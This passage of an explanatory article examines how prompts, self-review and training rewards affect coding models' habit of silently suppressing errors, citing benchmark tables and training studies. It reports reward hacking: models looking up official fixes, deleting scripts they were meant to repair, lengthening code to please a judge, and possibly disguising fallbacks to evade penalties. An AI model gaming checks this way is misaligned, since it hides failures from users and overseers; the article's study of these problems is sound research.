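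OpenAI tuned the whole prompt on internal tests of correctness, completeness and quality, among other things, but it doesn't report the effect of the rule on errors alone. It says the most critical parts of the prompt cover persistence, exploring the code, using tools and designing user interfaces.

The sample prompts in two later OpenAI guides, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*, don't include the rule. The coding prompt for GPT-6.2 includes instructions to reuse existing code, keep the code readable, avoid unnecessary helper functions, and skip new tests unless the user or the project requires them or existing tests would miss a specific regression. Skipping new tests could make suppressed errors harder to detect, since few existing tests require an error to be raised.

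The rule may have disappeared because the later guides offer short prompts for particular problems, and it didn't fit that format. OpenAI may also no longer think the rule necessary, since it describes GPT-6.2 Astra as writing better code than its predecessors.

Long lists of rules can also make a model perform worse. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), an article about OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6, reports that shorter system prompts raised scores in OpenAI's internal coding tests by 10% to 15% and cut costs by at least a third. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.

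*The Verification Horizon* contains a small experiment on the same problem, with a model that judged code instead of writing it. As the researchers improved the judge's instructions, the rate at which it picked the best of several programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. When they added long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures, the rate fell to 59.6%.

A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells the model not to add "error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen". It also tells the model to trust the program's own code and check data only where it enters from outside, as user input or from another company's service. Anthropic offers this prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to overengineer, and advises users to test such advice before applying it to other models. Anthropic's guide to the later Claude Fable 5 repeats the rule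 almost word for word.

OpenAI's rule is about what happens after a failure, while Anthropic's is about whether the failure can happen at all, so they give different results for the same code.

| Code | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `get_price` logs a warning and returns 0 when the database fails | forbids it | doesn't forbid it, because databases do fail |
| `item.get("price", 0)` on a supplier's data | forbids it | doesn't forbid it, because a supplier may leave out a price |
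| A check for a value that no caller ever passes, which raises a clear error | allows it | forbids it |
| A server's broad handler that sends one visitor an error page | forbids it, if the model reads the rule literally | allows it |

Anthropic's rule would remove much of the clutter in Karpathy's parody of a division function, but it would not correct Ben's 11-euro bill. OpenAI's rule would correct the bill but could also lead a model to remove a handler that keeps a server running.

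A project can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing its own instructions. Codex automatically reads them from a file named AGENTS.md, and OpenAI trained the model to follow such files closely. Anthropic recommends telling a model what to do instead of what not to do, and giving the reason. For the shop's checkout, that advice might lead to this instruction:

```text
If a price lookup fails, let the exception reach the checkout, which cancels
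the order. A default price would charge the customer the wrong amount.
```

Ren and colleagues' experiment supports being this specific. ChatGPT did best when the prompt gave both the exception's name and the condition that triggers it. But the exercises were short, and the researchers already knew which exception to expect.

### Asking for a second pass

Another approach is to have the model review and rewrite its own exception handlers after writing the code. In the general pattern Anthropic describes, the model writes a draft, reviews it against stated criteria and revises it. Each step is a separate request so that the user can inspect the results in between.

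For error handling, the review could ask the model to list every handler and default value in the patch, name the failure that triggers each one, and state what the caller receives. The model would then rewrite any code whose result a caller could mistake for a real one. `get_price` would fail this review because it returns 0 on failure, which is also the price of the shop's free catalogues.

The criteria a model uses to check its patch matter. If it checks only against the tests, it will approve any silent fallback that passes them. Repeated security reviews have produced overengineered code, which suggests that a vague request to make the code more robust may even lead the model to add exception handlers.

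A model reviewing its own code may also repeat the misjudgment it made while writing it. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent doing the work doesn't grade it.

Anthropic says that asking Claude to check its answer before finishing catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics, but it gives no figures and doesn't discuss error handling specifically. It says the exception is Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being asked. Old instructions to verify can make that model check excessively, so Anthropic recommends deleting them.

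### An experiment with prompts against "slop"

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions improve the code of agents that work on the same program for a long time. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a description. At each later one, it receives new requirements and extends its own code, without any record of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections.

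Hidden tests check the program at every checkpoint, including whether it still does what earlier checkpoints required. With a prompt that asked only for a correct program, none of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints.

The researchers also measured how wasteful the code was:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines of code)

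An automatic search for 137 patterns finds the wasteful lines. The researchers drew the patterns from code they had observed, good practice and complaints on social media. Their examples include variables used only once and repeated checks for an empty list. Verbosity therefore covers much besides error handling, and twenty copied lines count as much as twenty lines of pointless handlers.

A separate measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths. A function's complexity is its number of paths times the square root of its length. Exception handlers and `if` statements both add paths, so the measure doesn't isolate exception handling.

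Averaged over all checkpoints, the agents' verbosity was 0.44, compared with 0.19 in 473 human-written Python projects. It rose during 75.5% of the agents' runs, mostly because of duplicated code. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The rise therefore doesn't show that agents write more handlers per line as a program grows.

The prompt experiment used two alternatives to the plain prompt. The "anti-slop" prompt lists eight habits to minimize, and the first is "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal". The "plan-first" prompt has the same list and adds instructions to plan before coding, write a simple solution, cover all edge cases and then improve the code. The table gives the results for the three models that the researchers compared in detail.

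| Model | Prompt | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Checkpoints with core tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | plain | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | plain | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% | $0.90 |
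| | plan-first | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | plain | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% | $1.68 |
| | plan-first | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut verbosity by roughly 30%, and GPT 5.5's code came close to the human average. But the prompts mostly lowered the starting level, and the code still deteriorated at about the same rate afterwards. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to finish.

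The share of checkpoints with all tests passed also fell, by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and the cost per checkpoint rose by an average of 12.1%. GPT 5.5 went from 29 fully correct checkpoints to 18 with the anti-slop prompt. Chance may account for part of these drops, because the researchers list only one run for each combination of model and prompt here, and one early mistake can spoil every later checkpoint of a problem.

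The experiment shows that a paragraph of instructions can change a model's coding habits, but the results don't separate error handling from the other habits on the list, so it's unclear whether the models wrote fewer silent fallbacks.

### Rewarding quality as well as tests

In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), the announcement of its own coding model, Cognition reports that the model writes "fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks" because Cognition trained it to produce clean, maintainable code and not just code that passes tests. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped the company find high-quality examples for the model to learn from. The announcement gives figures for speed and for success on a coding benchmark, but none for exception handlers, and it mentions no comparison with the same model trained on tests alone.

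Cosine, another company that sells a coding agent, describes in *Training Against Slop* (2026) how it trained its model Lumen Outpost with reinforcement learning. The training system first checks whether an edit works and then grades its quality. The reward combines the two, so poor quality lowers it even if the edit completes the task.

The penalties cover unnecessary complexity, duplication of existing code, unused code, and departures from the surrounding project's conventions. None is specifically for error handling. A complexity penalty might discourage some handlers, but it would apply equally to a handler that returns 0.0 and one that raises a clearer error, because both add one branch. Supplying a default value, as in `item.get("price", 0)`, adds no branch.

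Cosine reports that its model scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from, on a test Cosine calls Slop-Bench. It describes this as an improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from about 20% to nearly 26%. Cosine tested its own product, and the result doesn't show whether error handling improved.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward may have less effect than it seems. Suppose a catch-all handler passes weak tests and earns 1 minus a penalty, a real fix earns 1, and a crash earns 0. If a company calculated advantages in groups of eight, as Kim and colleagues did for FrogNano, the handler's advantage would be as follows.

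| The eight attempts | No penalty | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 handler, 7 crashes | +2.65 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 1 handler, 1 real fix, 6 crashes | +1.73 | +1.30 | −0.38 |
| 1 handler, 7 real fixes | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

A penalty of 0.3 strongly discourages a catch-all handler on easy tasks, where most attempts find the real fix. It has no effect on a task where every other attempt crashes, because 0.7 is still the highest reward in the group and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.7 and a full reward of 1. According to the developers' theory, these hard tasks are where models learn to suppress errors. A penalty as large as the whole reward would remove the incentive there too, but a good patch penalized by mistake would then get no more reward than a crash.

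### Penalizing part of an attempt

A penalty can also apply to only part of an attempt. *The Verification Horizon* describes this method for a model in the Qwen family. During training, a monitor checks the record of each attempt, including its commands, network connections, edited files and final patch, against a list of high-risk patterns. If it finds a match, the training system penalizes the suspicious behavior at the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

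The listed patterns include searching for the pull request that originally fixed the bug and opening its code, but not exception handlers. The researchers regularly have an agent review new attempts, and they add any recurring shortcuts it finds to the list, because a stronger model may discover tricks nobody anticipated.

Across three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so the ordinary test score would have made the better-behaved model look worse. The same monitor supplied the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut missing from its list would have been neither penalised nor counted.

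A training system could in principle penalize the tokens of a handler that suppresses errors in this way, without penalizing the rest of the attempt, including any correct diagnosis of the bug. But catching an exception is often right, whereas looking up the official fix is cheating on nearly every training task. A list of patterns would therefore not be enough, and the system would also need a way to judge each handler in context.

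The same paper describes a training method that gets this judgment from users. The researchers collected 125,528 records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply as approval, rejection or neither. They trained a model towards behavior that users approved and away from behavior they rejected. It solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same records without the labels.

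This method should make silent fallbacks rarer if engineers reject them. But users can only object to a fallback they notice during the conversation. The Claude Code user whose program ran on sample data for three days would not have objected at the time.

### The risk of over-correction

A model that learns to avoid exception handlers may stop writing the ones a program needs, such as the one that keeps the shop's product page working without its reviews.

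Some of Orlanski and colleagues' hidden tests check how a program behaves when something goes wrong. With the plain prompt, agents passed 80.1% of these tests at the start of a problem and 62.2% at the end. The researchers don't give separate figures for the other prompts, so it is unclear whether the anti-slop prompt made models solve fewer checkpoints by removing necessary error handling or in some other way.

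An experiment in *The Verification Horizon* suggests that moderate penalties are safer. The researchers trained models on the engineers' conversations and varied the weight given to passages that users had rejected. With full weight on those passages, the model solved an average of 41.8% of the tasks in three benchmarks. Reducing the weight to 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and ignoring the passages altogether gave 37.2%. The researchers attribute this to the useful material that rejected passages still contain. An attempt with one bad exception handler probably also contains much that is useful, although the experiment only reduced the weight of rejected passages and did not penalize them.

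A model may also keep the fallback and change its form. This version of `parse_price` has no handler:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    digits = text.replace(".", "", 1)
    return float(text) if digits.isdigit() else 0.0
```

The version without `except` returns 45.5 for "45.50" and 0.0 for both "1,299" and "abc", exactly like the version with `except Exception`. A penalty on broad handlers would not apply to it, so training could favor it over the version with the handler. The fallback would then be harder for reviewers to find, because they could no longer search for `except`.

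None of these studies tested whether penalties on handlers have this effect, but models have adapted to other automatic checks, like the small model that deleted the PowerShell scripts it was supposed to repair. In *The Verification Horizon*, models trained on web design learned to write longer and longer code because a judge that looked only at the code and screenshots gave it higher scores. They stopped doing this when the researchers used a judge that scored how the page behaved when an automated browser operated it.

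A reward for error handling could likewise depend on what the program does when something fails. Training could switch off the review service and require the product page to still load, then switch off the price database and require the checkout to refuse the order. The first test would catch a model that had stopped writing handlers, and the second would catch one that had disguised its fallback.
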